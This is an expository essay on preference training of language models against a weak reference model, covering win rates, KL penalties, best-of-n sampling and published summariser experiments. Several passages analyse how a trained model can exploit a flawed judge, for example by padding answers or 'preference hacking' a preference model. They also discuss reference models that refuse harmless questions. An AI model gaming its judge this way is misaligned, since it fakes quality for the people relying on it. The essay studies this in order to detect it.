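# Training a language model to beat a weak reference model: gains that depend on the opponent

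## What it means to train a model to beat its own starting point

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat model. A developer first trains a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it on example answers. In preference training, the developer collects judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and trains the model to win such comparisons. The competing answer often comes from the model as it was before preference training, so the developer measures the new model, and sometimes trains it, by how often it beats its own starting point.

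How much a win rate against the old model reveals about the new one depends on the old model. Suppose the old model declined many harmless questions, answered in two lines, or had picked up an odd style from its training examples. A new model could win most comparisons by dropping those habits, without otherwise writing any better, but it would lose that advantage against a stronger opponent that didn't have them. A model that had improved across the board could have the same win rate against the old model.

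### The starting point and the judge

The starting point is usually a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which is a language model trained to imitate example answers but not yet trained on preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made one from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote the answers they thought a user would want, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them in sixteen passes over about 13,000 prompts. The model was overfitting after the first pass, as measured by its error on examples held back from training, but further passes still raised the ratings people gave it. A model trained this way picks up whatever the examples have in common, so it will write briefly if the contractors do, or decline questions that look delicate if they do.

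*Value Drifts* (2025) describes this order, SFT first and preference training second, as common practice, partly because it makes preference training more stable. The target in SFT is a single curated answer, whereas in preference training, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, it is a ranking of candidate answers.

A judge ranks the answers, and in OpenAI's project the judges were also contractors. Each ranked between four and nine answers to one prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Two judges agreed on a pair 72.6% of the time, so on roughly one pair in four a second judge would have picked the other answer. Ouyang and colleagues call that agreement high for such a loosely defined task, and it probably is, but it means that "better" here refers to what a group of people tended to prefer.

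The judge may also be a language model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving a model the prompt and both answers, asking it to choose the better one, and then refining its judgments with human data. Two common benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. *AIPO* (2024), which reports results on both, notes that AlpacaEval includes a length-controlled figure because longer answers can inflate the scores a model judge gives.

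The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's, with ties counting as half. Munos and colleagues write P(y ≻ y′ | x) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′ on prompt x. The win rate of one model over another, P(π ≻ π′), is the average of this probability over randomly drawn prompts and answers from each model. Since P(π ≻ π′) = 1 − P(π′ ≻ π), any model scores one half against itself.

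OpenAI used this number to evaluate its models. It compared them all with its largest SFT model, which it chose as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. It did not take the further step of training a model to increase the number.

### From yardstick to objective

The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

P(π ≻ μ) − τ·KL(π, μ)

A policy is a model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Here π is the policy in training and μ is the reference policy, the fixed SFT model. The first term is the win rate of π over μ. In the second, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved from μ. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) over prompts x and answers y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to answers that μ would rarely give. The positive number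 τ sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, state the objective more generally, with one symbol for the opponent and another for the policy from which the penalty measures movement. These policies can differ, but both are μ when a model trains against its own starting point.

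Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to stop the model from over-optimising an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. Munos and colleagues give a related reason, which is that a learned judge may be more accurate on answers like those the reference policy produces.

Before training, π and μ are the same model, so the win rate is one half, the penalty is zero and the objective stands at 0.5. No policy can push the first term above 1. The best policy therefore has a KL of at most 1/(2τ), because beyond that distance the penalty would cost more than a perfect record could earn. The solution has a simple form:

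π*(y|x) ∝ μ(y|x) · exp(P(y ≻ μ | x)/τ)

The best policy multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by a factor that increases with how often that answer beats the SFT model. When τ is 0.1, this factor is e⁴, or about 55, times as large for an answer that wins 90% of the time as for one that wins half the time. If the SFT model gives an answer zero probability, the best policy does too, however good the answer is.

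OpenAI's earlier method maximises a learned score instead. A second network, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to give each answer one number r(x, y), and training maximises the average of r minus the same kind of penalty. The link between scores and wins is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the score difference alone fixes the probability of winning:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

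Under that assumption a score difference is the logarithm of the odds of winning, and maximising the average score amounts to maximising average log odds against the opponent. Log odds and win rates reward different things. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the win rate. In log odds it is worth as much as raising an even contest to 91%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point to the extreme case, an answer that always beats its rival. The Bradley-Terry score gap is then infinite, and no KL penalty, however heavy, keeps any probability on the loser. A win rate stops at 1, so the penalty keeps its grip. (They add that reward models in practice fall short of infinite scores, which makes the ordinary scored method safer than its formula suggests.)

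The policy with the highest average score can lose more than half of its comparisons with another policy. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three answers whose scores are 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and allow only policies that give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two answers earns an average score of 0.73, while always giving the third earns 0.69. But the third answer wins 50.5% of comparisons with the mixture. It usually loses to the second answer, but it is compared twice as often with the first, which it usually beats, and the win rate doesn't count how large each defeat is.

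A learned score still depends partly on an opponent, although its formula, unlike the win-rate objective, doesn't include one. Munos and colleagues argue that a reward model's scores depend on the answers it learned from, and most of OpenAI's comparison data came from its SFT models.

### Why this opponent, and why win rate

The SFT model is a convenient opponent because the developer has already built it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes it as the usual reference model and the usual initialisation for preference training. Because it never changes, the developer can generate its answers once and reuse them for the whole run. The developer also needs it to compute the KL penalty, which depends on how likely the SFT model would have been to give each answer. This last reason does not apply to methods that train without a reference policy, such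 as SimPO, which *Value Drifts* describes. In one of the training runs that Munos and colleagues report, the SFT model is the starting point, the anchor of the KL penalty and the fixed opponent.

These reasons make the SFT model a convenient opponent, but not necessarily an informative one. OpenAI had a better reason for its choice in 2022, when its baseline ranked in the middle of the group. But the same model would rank at the bottom of a group in which every other model has had preference training.

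Win rate itself has a firmer defence. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that only a form of win rate meets two demands they make of a sensible evaluation based on preference data. Such data are collected by drawing a prompt, drawing two answers to it and recording which one the judge picked. The evaluation should be consistent with the judge's preferences, so that a model gains by giving answers the judge favours, and with prevalence, so that common prompts and answers weigh more than rare ones. The family that meets both demands includes any increasing function of the probability of winning, averaged over answers from the model and from an opponent. Plain win rate belongs to it, as does the log-odds version, which is the average score when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

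Zhang and Ranganath argue persuasively that someone who has only comparisons should evaluate a model by its win rate. They leave the choice of opponent, which they call the anchor, to the user. That choice does not affect the best policy under some assumptions about preferences, but matters considerably under others. Evaluating by win rate also does not compensate for a poor judge, since respecting the judge's preferences includes respecting the mistaken ones. Zhang and Ranganath find that training directly for win rate works less well in practice than the theory suggests, because the optimisation is hard.

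### One prompt, three easy wins

A user might ask a model, "How do I get rid of a wasps' nest under my porch roof?" A good answer would include advice to work at dusk, when the wasps are in the nest and sluggish, spray from a distance with a clear way out, stay off ladders, and call a professional if the nest is large or anyone nearby is allergic.

Suppose the SFT model refuses, saying that it cannot help with harming animals. The answer "Buy a can of wasp spray and follow the label" would rightly beat that refusal, but it is still a poor answer because it doesn't mention the time of day, the ladder or the allergy.

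Or suppose the SFT model answers in two lines, telling the reader to spray the wasp nest at dusk and knock it down the next day. A rival answer could repeat those steps and add four paragraphs on the life cycle of wasps and the importance of safety. Many judges would find the longer answer more thorough, though the added paragraphs contain nothing the reader can use.

In the last version, the SFT model answers at decent length but gives its advice as a dialogue between two gardeners. One of them recommends spraying at noon, when many of the wasps are out of the nest and will come back. A plain paragraph with the same bad advice beats this answer because nobody wanted a dialogue.

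The KL penalty does little to discourage such wins when the SFT model shows the fault only sometimes. Suppose it refuses the wasp question in half of its attempts, and the judge always prefers an answer to a refusal. A policy that keeps the SFT model's answers unchanged but drops the refusals has a win rate of 75% on this prompt, at a KL of log 2, or about 0.69. This change improves the KL-penalized objective for any τ below about 0.36. Writing a better answer than the SFT model is ever likely to write incurs a much larger KL penalty.

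### Three explanations for a high win rate

An *opponent-specific gain* is the part of a win rate that comes from faults peculiar to one opponent and does not carry over to others. The policy that only drops refusals has this kind of gain. Its 75% win rate falls to 50% against a model that always answers and answers equally well. The plain paragraph that beat the gardeners' dialogue is another example, since most other models would not have written a dialogue. An opponent-specific gain can still be a real improvement. A person who asks a harmless question is better off with a usable answer than with a refusal. But this improvement covers only the prompts that the old model refused, and it is not evidence of better answers to other prompts.

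A weak opponent can also make a real but modest gain look large. Suppose the longer answer to the wasp question adds one useful line to the original two, a warning about the ladder. That is better advice against any opponent, but against a two-line reference it may win nearly every time. To see the scale, suppose the Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for the SFT model, 2.2 for the trained model and 4 for a strong outside model. The trained model then beats the SFT model 90% of the time. It beats the strong model 14% of the time, up from 2% for the SFT model. Unlike an opponent-specific gain, this one carries over to the strong model, but a reader who saw only the 90% win rate would not know that the trained model still loses most comparisons with a good opponent.

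In the four paragraphs on the life cycle of wasps, by contrast, the trained model has learned to exploit a flaw in the judge, who mistakes length for thoroughness. This can beat many opponents under the same judge, but the advantage disappears under a more careful one.

The two natural tests are therefore to change the opponent and to change the judge, but neither is conclusive alone. Padding helps most against a two-line reference and little against an opponent that already pads, so its advantage can shrink against a new opponent, just as an opponent-specific gain does. Telling the two apart also requires changing the judge or reading the extra paragraphs to see whether they add anything.

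## Theory: when the best answer depends on the opponent

A weak opponent raises every decent model's win rate, but it does not always change which answer is best. If a judge behaves as though each answer had a single score, the answer that does best against a poor opponent also does best against a good one. Training against a poor SFT model then still favors the right answer, even if the win rate overstates the model's quality. Judges do not always behave this way, and even when they do, a KL penalty or a small model can make the result of training depend on the opponent.

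### One score, one best answer

Suppose the judge's choices on a prompt x follow a score s(x, y), so that

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = F(s(x, y) − s(x, y′))

for some increasing function F. The Bradley-Terry model is the case in which F is σ. Let y* be the highest-scoring answer, y any other answer, and z whatever the opponent happens to write. Because y* scores at least as high as y, its margin over z is at least as large, and because F is increasing, y* beats z at least as often as y does. This holds for every z, so it also holds on average, however the opponent spreads its probability over answers. A policy that gives the top-scoring answer to every prompt therefore has the highest possible win rate against any opponent, whether that opponent refuses everything or writes superbly.

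In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath prove a version of this for the Bradley-Terry model with finite scores. Their version also covers every increasing function of the probability of winning, so plain win rate and its log-odds variant have the same best policies. The proof additionally requires that the developer can reach the ideal policy.

A biased judge does not necessarily make the best answer depend on the opponent. If the judge gives a fixed bonus for every extra paragraph, whatever the other answer looks like, the bonus becomes part of the answer's score. The best answer by that score may be a bad one, but it is the same against every opponent, so replacing the opponent would not help. The best answer can change with the opponent when the judge's error depends on which two answers are being compared.

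### Padded, terse and complete

Take the terse two-line answer about the wasps' nest again, along with its padded rival. Add a complete answer that is shorter than the padded one but covers the ladder, the escape route and the allergy. Suppose the judge's preferences are as follows (the figures are invented):

| Answer | Wins against terse | Wins against padded | Wins against complete |
|---|---|---|---|
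| Terse | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Padded | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Complete | 70% | 70% | 50% |

The complete answer beats both of the others. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and most people would call it the best answer. But the padded answer does better against a reference that always gives the terse answer, winning 80% of the time compared with 70% for the complete answer. A developer who trained against that reference without a KL penalty would get a model that pads. It would win 80% of the time against the reference but only 30% against a model that gives complete answers.

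A hurried judge could easily have these preferences. When one answer is two lines long and the other fills a page, the judge decides by length, which helps the padded answer beat the short one even more often than the complete answer does. When both answers run to several paragraphs, the judge can't decide by length, so he has to read them and notices that one leaves out the ladder.

The win rates in the table violate *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if a beats b at least half the time, and b beats c at least half the time, then a beats c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The complete answer beats the padded one 70% of the time and the padded one beats the terse one 80% of the time, so the complete answer would have to beat the terse one at least 80% of the time. It wins only 70%. (The Bradley-Terry model is stricter and would put the figure at 90%.)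 The table does satisfy the weaker condition that a beats c at least half the time, so it contains no cycle.

Strong stochastic transitivity is enough to restore the baseline result, even without a score. Under this condition, if a beats b at least half the time, then a does at least as well as b against any third answer c. If b beats c at least half the time, this follows directly from the condition. If b usually loses to c and a does not, a does better than b. If both usually lose to c, then c beats a and a beats b, so c must beat b at least as often as it beats a. The answer at the top of the ranking is therefore a best response to every opponent.

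The padded answer does 10 points better than the complete one against a terse opponent, and 20 points worse against a padded or a complete one. Padding is therefore the best response only if the reference is terse in more than two-thirds of its attempts. At least with these numbers, it would take a strong habit of terseness in the reference, rather than an occasional lapse, to favor padding.

Maximising a learned score has the same problem. Munos and colleagues prove that when a Bradley-Terry reward model is fitted to unlimited comparisons between answers drawn from one policy, its scores imply the correct win rate over that policy for every answer the policy can give. Since the implied win rate rises with the score, the reward model ranks answers by how often they beat the policy that generated the data. Suppose that policy gives terse answers 80% of the time, padded answers 10% and complete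 answers 10%. If padded answers beat it 72% of the time and complete answers 68%, the reward model gives padded answers the top score, although the judge prefers the complete answer to the padded one in 70% of direct comparisons.

Preferences can also form a cycle, so that no answer beats all the others. Munos and colleagues show that this can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent. In their example, three people each rank answers A, B and C, and by a two-to-one majority the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, give a general version with three groups of annotators, where a cycle appears whenever every group is smaller than half the population. Each answer then has a different best response. The answer that a reward model ranks highest also depends on which pairs the annotators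 compared. If they never compare A with C, the model ranks A highest, and other omissions can put B or C first. Pásztor and colleagues cite studies that found cycles in human preference data and in judgments by language models. One approach is to drop the fixed opponent and look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

### When the best answer is out of reach

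The baseline proof assumes that a policy can give the best answer to every prompt. A small model may be unable to do this, and a KL penalty may outweigh the benefit of doing it. The best policy can then depend on the opponent, even if the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge perfectly.

In a constrained three-answer example from Munos and colleagues, which of two policies does better depends on the opponent. The answers are poor, fair and excellent, with scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A steady policy always gives the fair answer. An erratic policy gives the excellent answer one time in three, the most the constraint allows, and the poor answer otherwise. Their preference table implies that against an opponent that always gives the poor answer, the steady policy has the higher win rate, 66.7% to 63.3%. Against an opponent that always gives the excellent answer, the erratic policy does better,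 23.3% to 18.2%. A fair answer usually beats a poor one, so giving excellent answers helps the erratic policy little against the first opponent. A fair answer usually loses to an excellent one, whereas the erratic policy gives an equally good answer a third of the time.

Restricted policies can form a cycle even under a judge who never makes a mistake. Munos and colleagues give an example based on an old dice puzzle. Suppose nine answers have quality ranks from 1 to 9 and the judge always picks the higher rank. One policy gives the answers ranked 2, 4 and 9 equally often, another gives 1, 6 and 8, and a third gives 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine comparisons.

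In practice the trade-off is more likely to be between prompts. Suppose a reference model refuses 20% of prompts, answers 30% tersely and answers 50% adequately. Policy A mostly repairs the refusals and the terse answers. Policy B refuses the same prompts as the reference but writes better answers to the rest. The figures in this table are also invented:

| What the reference does | Share of prompts | A against reference | B against reference | A against stronger model | B against stronger model |
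|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 20% | 95% | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Answers tersely | 30% | 75% | 65% | 30% | 45% |
| Answers adequately | 50% | 50% | 65% | 30% | 45% |
| All prompts | 100% | 66.5% | 62% | 30% | 37% |

A developer who compared A and B only against the reference would choose A, which leads by 4.5 points. Against the stronger model, A trails B by 7 points. A leads against the reference only because of the refused prompts, which add 9 points to its lead. The terse prompts add 3, and the adequate prompts subtract 7.5. The stronger model answers the prompts that the reference refused, so A's advantage on them shrinks to 5 points, while B's better writing gives it a 12-point advantage on the other prompts.

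On the terse prompts in the table, A does better than B against the reference but worse against the stronger model. This reversal deserves suspicion, because a single score could not produce it if each policy wrote answers of constant quality. Answers of uneven quality could explain it, as with the erratic policy above, and so could a judge whose errors depend on the pair. But a reversal can also occur without an erratic policy or such a judge. Suppose the reference refuses 20% of prompts and answers the rest adequately, and a single score describes every comparison. The first policy differs from the reference only in answering the refused prompts adequately, which beats a refusal 95% of the time. The second still refuses those prompts but improves its other answers until they beat the reference's 60% of the time. Against the reference, the first policy's win rate is 59% and the second's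 is 58%. Against a model that beats adequate answers 70% of the time, the first policy's win rate is 30% and the second's is about 32%. This reversal is small, and it would vanish if the second policy's improvement were a little smaller.

A policy that answered like A on the refused prompts and like B on the others would win 71% of comparisons with the reference and 42% with the stronger model. Both win rates are higher than A's or B's. Whether training can find such a policy depends partly on what the model can learn and partly on how much each change adds to the KL penalty.

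### What the KL penalty does to a large lead

The penalised objective has an exact solution on each prompt. Write w(y) for P(y ≻ μ | x), the rate at which answer y beats the reference. The objective on that prompt is

Σ π(y)·w(y) − τ·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/μ(y))

Since w(y) equals τ·log exp(w(y)/τ), the two sums combine into

−τ·Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / (μ(y)·exp(w(y)/τ)) )

Let Z be the sum of μ(y)·exp(w(y)/τ) over all answers, and let π*(y) = μ(y)·exp(w(y)/τ)/Z, which is a proper probability distribution. The objective then becomes

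τ·log Z − τ·KL(π, π*)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π*. This is the formula from the previous section. Zhang and Ranganath derive it the same way in *Preference learning made easy* and refer readers to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues.

The formula depends on an answer's quality only through its win rate over the reference, and a win rate can't exceed 1. With τ at 0.1, an answer that wins 99% of the time gets a weighting factor only e^0.4, or 1.49, times that of an answer that wins 95%, even though under the Bradley-Terry model the better answer would beat the other 84% of the time. If the reference instead wrote answers as good as the one that wins 95%, the better answer would win 84% of the time and the other 50%, and the ratio of their weighting factors would be about 30. The weak reference compresses the difference between the same two answers, which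 is what saturation means in training.

An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the reference refuses a prompt in 90% of attempts, gives an adequate answer in 9% and gives a good answer in 1%. An adequate answer beats a refusal 95% of the time, a good answer beats a refusal 99% of the time, and a good answer beats an adequate one 84% of the time. These win rates are consistent with giving each type of response a single score. With τ at 0.1, the best policy refuses 8.6% of the time. When it answers, it gives the good answer 18% of the time, up from 10% for the reference. If the reference never refused but gave adequate and good answers in the same proportions, the best policy would give the good answer 77% of the time.

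This is a different failure from the padded answer. The good answer is the best one against either reference, and both training runs move towards it, but training against the refusing reference gives little extra reward for improving on an adequate answer. Developers can reduce the effect by lowering τ, though a smaller penalty also makes it easier for the model to exploit the judge. They can also maximise the average score instead of the win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that objective does not depend on the opponent, so the relative weight of the good and adequate answers would be the same for both references. This assumes that the reward model's scores are accurate, which is harder to ensure when nearly all the training comparisons involve refusals.

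The penalty also affects how much training improves the model on each prompt. When the penalty is heavy, the gain in win rate on a prompt is roughly the variance of w(y) across the reference's own answers, divided by τ, so an erratic reference is easier to improve on than a consistently mediocre one. Suppose the reference refuses a prompt half the time and the judge always prefers an answer to a refusal. Its answers then have win rates of 75% and its refusals 25%, and with τ at 1 training gains about 6 points. On another prompt, half of the reference's answers might have win rates of 55% and half 45%, which would give a gain of only a quarter of a point. Zhang and Ranganath prove a similar but exact rule for a simpler method, in which the developer draws pairs of answers from the model and fine-tunes it on the winners. Ideally, the resulting model's win rate over the original is one half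 plus twice the variance, averaged over prompts. That comes to 62.5% on the prompt with the refusals and 50.5% on the other.

If the reference in the padding example gives terse answers 80% of the time, padded answers 10% and complete answers 10%, the best policy at τ = 0.1 gives padded answers 45% of the time, complete answers 30% and terse answers 24%. Complete answers become more common, but padded answers increase more. If the developer then made this policy the reference, the complete answer would become the best response, because the new reference would be terse far less than two-thirds of the time. Updating the reference would correct the error in this example, but it might not when preferences form a cycle.

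### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling is the clearest example of saturation. It draws n answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that this answer beats a single answer from the same model n/(n+1) of the time, at a KL divergence from that model of log n − (n−1)/n. They assume that the judge always prefers the answer with the higher score and that scores vary continuously, so ties never occur.

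The n answers and the base model's single answer all come from the same distribution, so each of the n+1 is equally likely to be the best. The base model's answer is the best with probability 1/(n+1), and otherwise the best of the n answers wins, which gives a win rate of n/(n+1).

Best-of-99 therefore beats the base model 99% of the time, and best-of-999 beats it 99.9% of the time, so the two look nearly identical on a leaderboard that compares each with the base model. When they are compared directly, best-of-999 wins 91% of the time, because the best of all 1,098 answers comes from the larger group with probability 999/1,098. In general, best-of-m beats best-of-n with probability m/(m+n).

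Gui and colleagues also calculate the highest win rate that any policy can have over its base at a given KL. Best-of-n comes within one percentage point of this maximum for every n. In their setting, the best policy has the closed form derived above, where τ sets how strongly it favours high scores. With τ at 0.1, its win rate is 90% and its KL is about 1.30, close to best-of-9 (90% and 1.31). For small τ, the win rate is close to 1 − τ.

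None of these formulas includes the quality of the base model. Best-of-9 sampling has a 90% win rate over its base model whether that model is bad or excellent. A model's win rate over its own starting point therefore measures how strongly it selects among answers the starting point could already give, not how good those answers are.

The assumption of continuous scores matters when the base model's answers fall into a few classes. In one example in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the win rate levels off at 75% and the KL at log 2, however large n becomes. The SFT model that refused the wasp question half the time would have the same limits if its answers were all equally good, because once there are enough draws for the policy to always answer, more draws can't improve the result.

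A small KL also doesn't guarantee that a model has changed only in useful ways. In their experiments, Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that the estimated KL did not reflect, so a developer's KL penalty may not prevent padding.

### Predicting a direct comparison

When two trained models have both played the same reference, their win rates imply how they should fare against each other. Let p(A) and p(B) be the win rates of models A and B over the reference. If each model had one score, the log odds of p(A) would be A's lead over the reference, and likewise for B. Subtracting the two gives A's lead over B, so the predicted head-to-head win rate is

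P(A ≻ B) ≈ σ(logit p(A) − logit p(B)), where logit p = log(p/(1 − p))

This is equivalent to dividing A's odds of beating the reference by B's. If A beats the reference 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, and if B does so 75% of the time, its odds are 3 to 1. A should then beat B with odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time. If the direct comparison gives a very different result, at least one model's win rate against the reference probably reflects something that does not carry over to other opponents.

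Best-of-n policies pass this test exactly. Best-of-n has odds of n to 1 against the base, so the predicted odds of best-of-999 over best-of-99 are 999 to 99, which are the true odds. The padded answer fails the test. It wins 80% of the time against the terse reference and the complete answer wins 70%, so it is predicted to beat the complete answer 63% of the time, but it wins only 30%. For policies A and B in the table of refusals, the predicted winner depends on which opponent is used to measure the win rates. Win rates against the reference predict that A beats B 55% of the time, while win rates against the stronger model predict 42%.

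Results from Pásztor and colleagues let us try this with real models. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with three methods and compared every pair. RLOO maximises a learned reward, and Nash-MD-PG, which Munos and colleagues developed, looks for a Nash equilibrium. Pásztor and colleagues' own method trains one model to act both as a Leader, which answers the prompt, and as a Follower, which sees the Leader's answer and tries to improve on it. The win rates over the original model were 59.3% for RLOO, 72.1% for Nash-MD-PG, 73.4% for the Leader and 80.0% for the Follower. The predictions below are based on these four win rates.

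| Comparison | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG over RLOO | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| Leader over RLOO | 65.4% | 61.3% |
| Follower over RLOO | 73.3% | 65.6% |
| Leader over Nash-MD-PG | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Follower over Nash-MD-PG | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Follower over Leader | 59.2% | 60.5% |

The test predicts the right winner in every pair. It is accurate to within 1.5 points for pairs without RLOO, but it overstates the other methods' lead over RLOO by three to eight points. This could mean that part of their advantage over the original model is specific to that model, but the errors are modest, and ordinary variation between prompts could also explain them. The observed figures are average scores from a preference model rather than counts of wins by an outside judge, so the comparison cannot reveal a flaw in the preference model itself.

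Variation between prompts can make the test misleading because a win rate is an average, and the log odds of an average differ from the average of the log odds. Suppose A beats the reference 99% of the time on half the prompts and 50% on the rest, for an average of 74.5%, while B beats it 73% of the time on every prompt. From these averages, the test predicts that A beats B 52% of the time. But if the Bradley-Terry model holds on each prompt, A beats B 97% of the time on the first half and 27% on the rest, which averages to 62%. The prediction is wrong even though nothing about A's gain is specific to the reference. Applying the test separately to each kind of prompt would remove much of this error but leave fewer comparisons in each group.

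The test can also miss an opponent-specific gain that both models share. If A and B have each learned to pad their answers, and each beats a terse reference 80% of the time for that reason alone, the test predicts that A will beat B 50% of the time, and the actual rate will match. Only an opponent without the reference's fault would reveal the problem. When a result does differ from the prediction, the test cannot show whether the cause is a fault in the reference or an error that the judge makes only with certain pairs.

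Sampling noise becomes severe when win rates approach 100%. A model that wins 495 of 500 comparisons has odds of 99 to 1, and five more losses would cut them to 49 to 1. The 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is about 97.7% to 99.6%. Against a rival whose true win rate is 98%, that range gives a predicted win rate between 46% and 83%. This matters for the summarisation models that Munos and colleagues trained, which beat their common reference between 94% and 99% of the time.

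## A controlled experiment: summarisers trained against different opponents

Munos and colleagues trained the same summariser against eight opponents, ranging from its own current version to the fixed SFT model. The version trained only against the SFT model beat it 94.3% of the time but lost to every other trained model in the study, usually by a wide margin. They suspect that this version overfitted to its opponent, but their figures are also consistent with it improving in much the same way as the others, only less.

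### The set-up

The training data came from TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries. Munos and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy, T5X-L (770 million parameters), on example summaries, and started every run from the resulting SFT model. The judge during training was a preference model, T5X-XL (three billion parameters), which takes two summaries and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. It was trained on 92,820 human comparisons and predicted the human preference for about 78% of a test set of clear-cut pairs.

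At each of 10,000 training steps, the policy π writes a summary y, the opponent writes a summary y′, and the preference model compares them. The update then changes the probability of y in proportion to

P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ·log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x))

with τ at 0.008. The runs differ in who writes y′. The opponent π′ is a mixture of the current policy and the SFT model μ:

log π′(y|x) = (1 − β)·log π(y|x) + β·log μ(y|x) + constant

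When β is 0, the opponent is the current policy, which is called self-play. When β is 1, the opponent is the SFT model throughout, and Munos and colleagues call the resulting model BR, for best response. For values in between, the opponent is a mixture of the two models. Sampling whole summaries from this mixture would be impractical, so they approximate it by mixing the two models' scores for each next token.

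The mixture multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them, so the intermediate opponents are closer to the current policy than an average with the same β would be. Suppose the SFT model misses the point of a text in half of its summaries and the current policy does so in 1%. The opponent then misses the point 9% of the time at β = 0.5 and 24% of the time at β = 0.75. Once the policy rarely shows a fault, most of these opponents rarely show it either, and only BR still trains against an opponent that shows it as often as the SFT model does.

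For comparison, Munos and colleagues trained an RLHF model, which maximises a learned score instead of a win rate. They then compared every pair of models using two judges, the preference model from training and PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model that had no part in the training. PaLM 2 Large compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of models.

### Similar wins over the reference, very different models

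| Opponent in training | Wins over SFT, outside judge | Wins over RLHF, outside judge | Wins over SFT, training judge | Wins over RLHF, training judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 98.1% | 74.1% |
| β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 98.6% | 76.9% |
| β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 98.3% | 75.2% |
| β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 98.2% | 74.4% |
| β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 97.9% | 66.1% |
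| β = 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 97.0% | 45.0% |
| β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 96.7% | 34.0% |
| β = 1 (BR) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 93.3% | 16.7% |

The RLHF model beat the SFT model 99.0% of the time with the outside judge and 97.5% with the training judge. The 95% margins of error are at most 2.3 points for the outside judge and 3.2 for the training judge, and they are smaller for win rates near 100%.

The choice of training opponent had a large effect that is hard to see from the wins over SFT, where all eight models did very well. With the outside judge, the win rates of the models trained at β = 0.5 and β = 1 differ by four points against SFT but by 35 points against the RLHF model. In direct comparisons, BR won 14.8% of the time against the RLHF model, 21.1% against self-play and 16.3% against the model trained at β = 0.125. Its best result against any of the other twelve trained models was 36.0%.

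These eight runs had the same data, starting point, penalty and number of steps, so the opponent is the likely cause of the differences. The results also change fairly steadily once β passes 0.5, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance. The opponent's effect on BR is harder to establish.

### The case for overfitting

Munos and colleagues raise the possibility of "preference hacking", in which BR adapts too closely to the preference model by overfitting to the SFT policy. (Their discussion describes BR as trained to beat self-play and gives 94% as its win rate against self-play. This must be a slip, since their table has 94.3% against the SFT model and 21.1% against self-play.)

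The suggestion combines two of the explanations for a high win rate: a flaw in the judge and a fault peculiar to the opponent. If BR had mainly learned to exploit the training judge, it should do worse with a different judge, but its results are about the same. Against the SFT model, it wins 93.3% of the time with the training judge and 94.3% with the outside judge. Against the RLHF model, it wins 16.7% and 14.8% of the time. Both differences are within sampling error. The self-play model is more likely to have exploited the training judge, because its win rate against the RLHF model is 74.1% with that judge and only 48.9% with the outside judge. These comparisons don't rule out a bias that both judges share.

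BR has the lowest win rate over the SFT model of all thirteen trained models, with either judge, whereas a model that had overfitted to the SFT policy should be unusually good at beating it. In the idealised setting of best-of-n sampling, the exact best response at τ = 0.008 would win about 99% of the time. BR could still be the best response once the KL penalty is counted, but only if it stayed much closer to the SFT model than the other models did. Self-play's win rate is 4.8 points higher than BR's with the training judge, which at this τ offsets the penalty for an extra KL of 6. The win-rate tables do not include each model's KL, so this remains possible, but a model that stayed so close to the SFT model would hardly be overfitted.

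The formula for predicting direct comparisons, which assumes a single quality scale, gives another test. The predictions below follow from the win rates Munos and colleagues published, though they did not make these predictions themselves. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals that allow for sampling error in those win rates.

| Model compared with BR | Predicted, outside judge | Observed | Predicted, training judge | Observed |
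|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 85.7% (79–91%) | 85.2% | 73.7% (64–82%) | 83.3% |
| Self-play | 77.8% (70–84%) | 78.9% | 78.8% (69–86%) | 91.8% |
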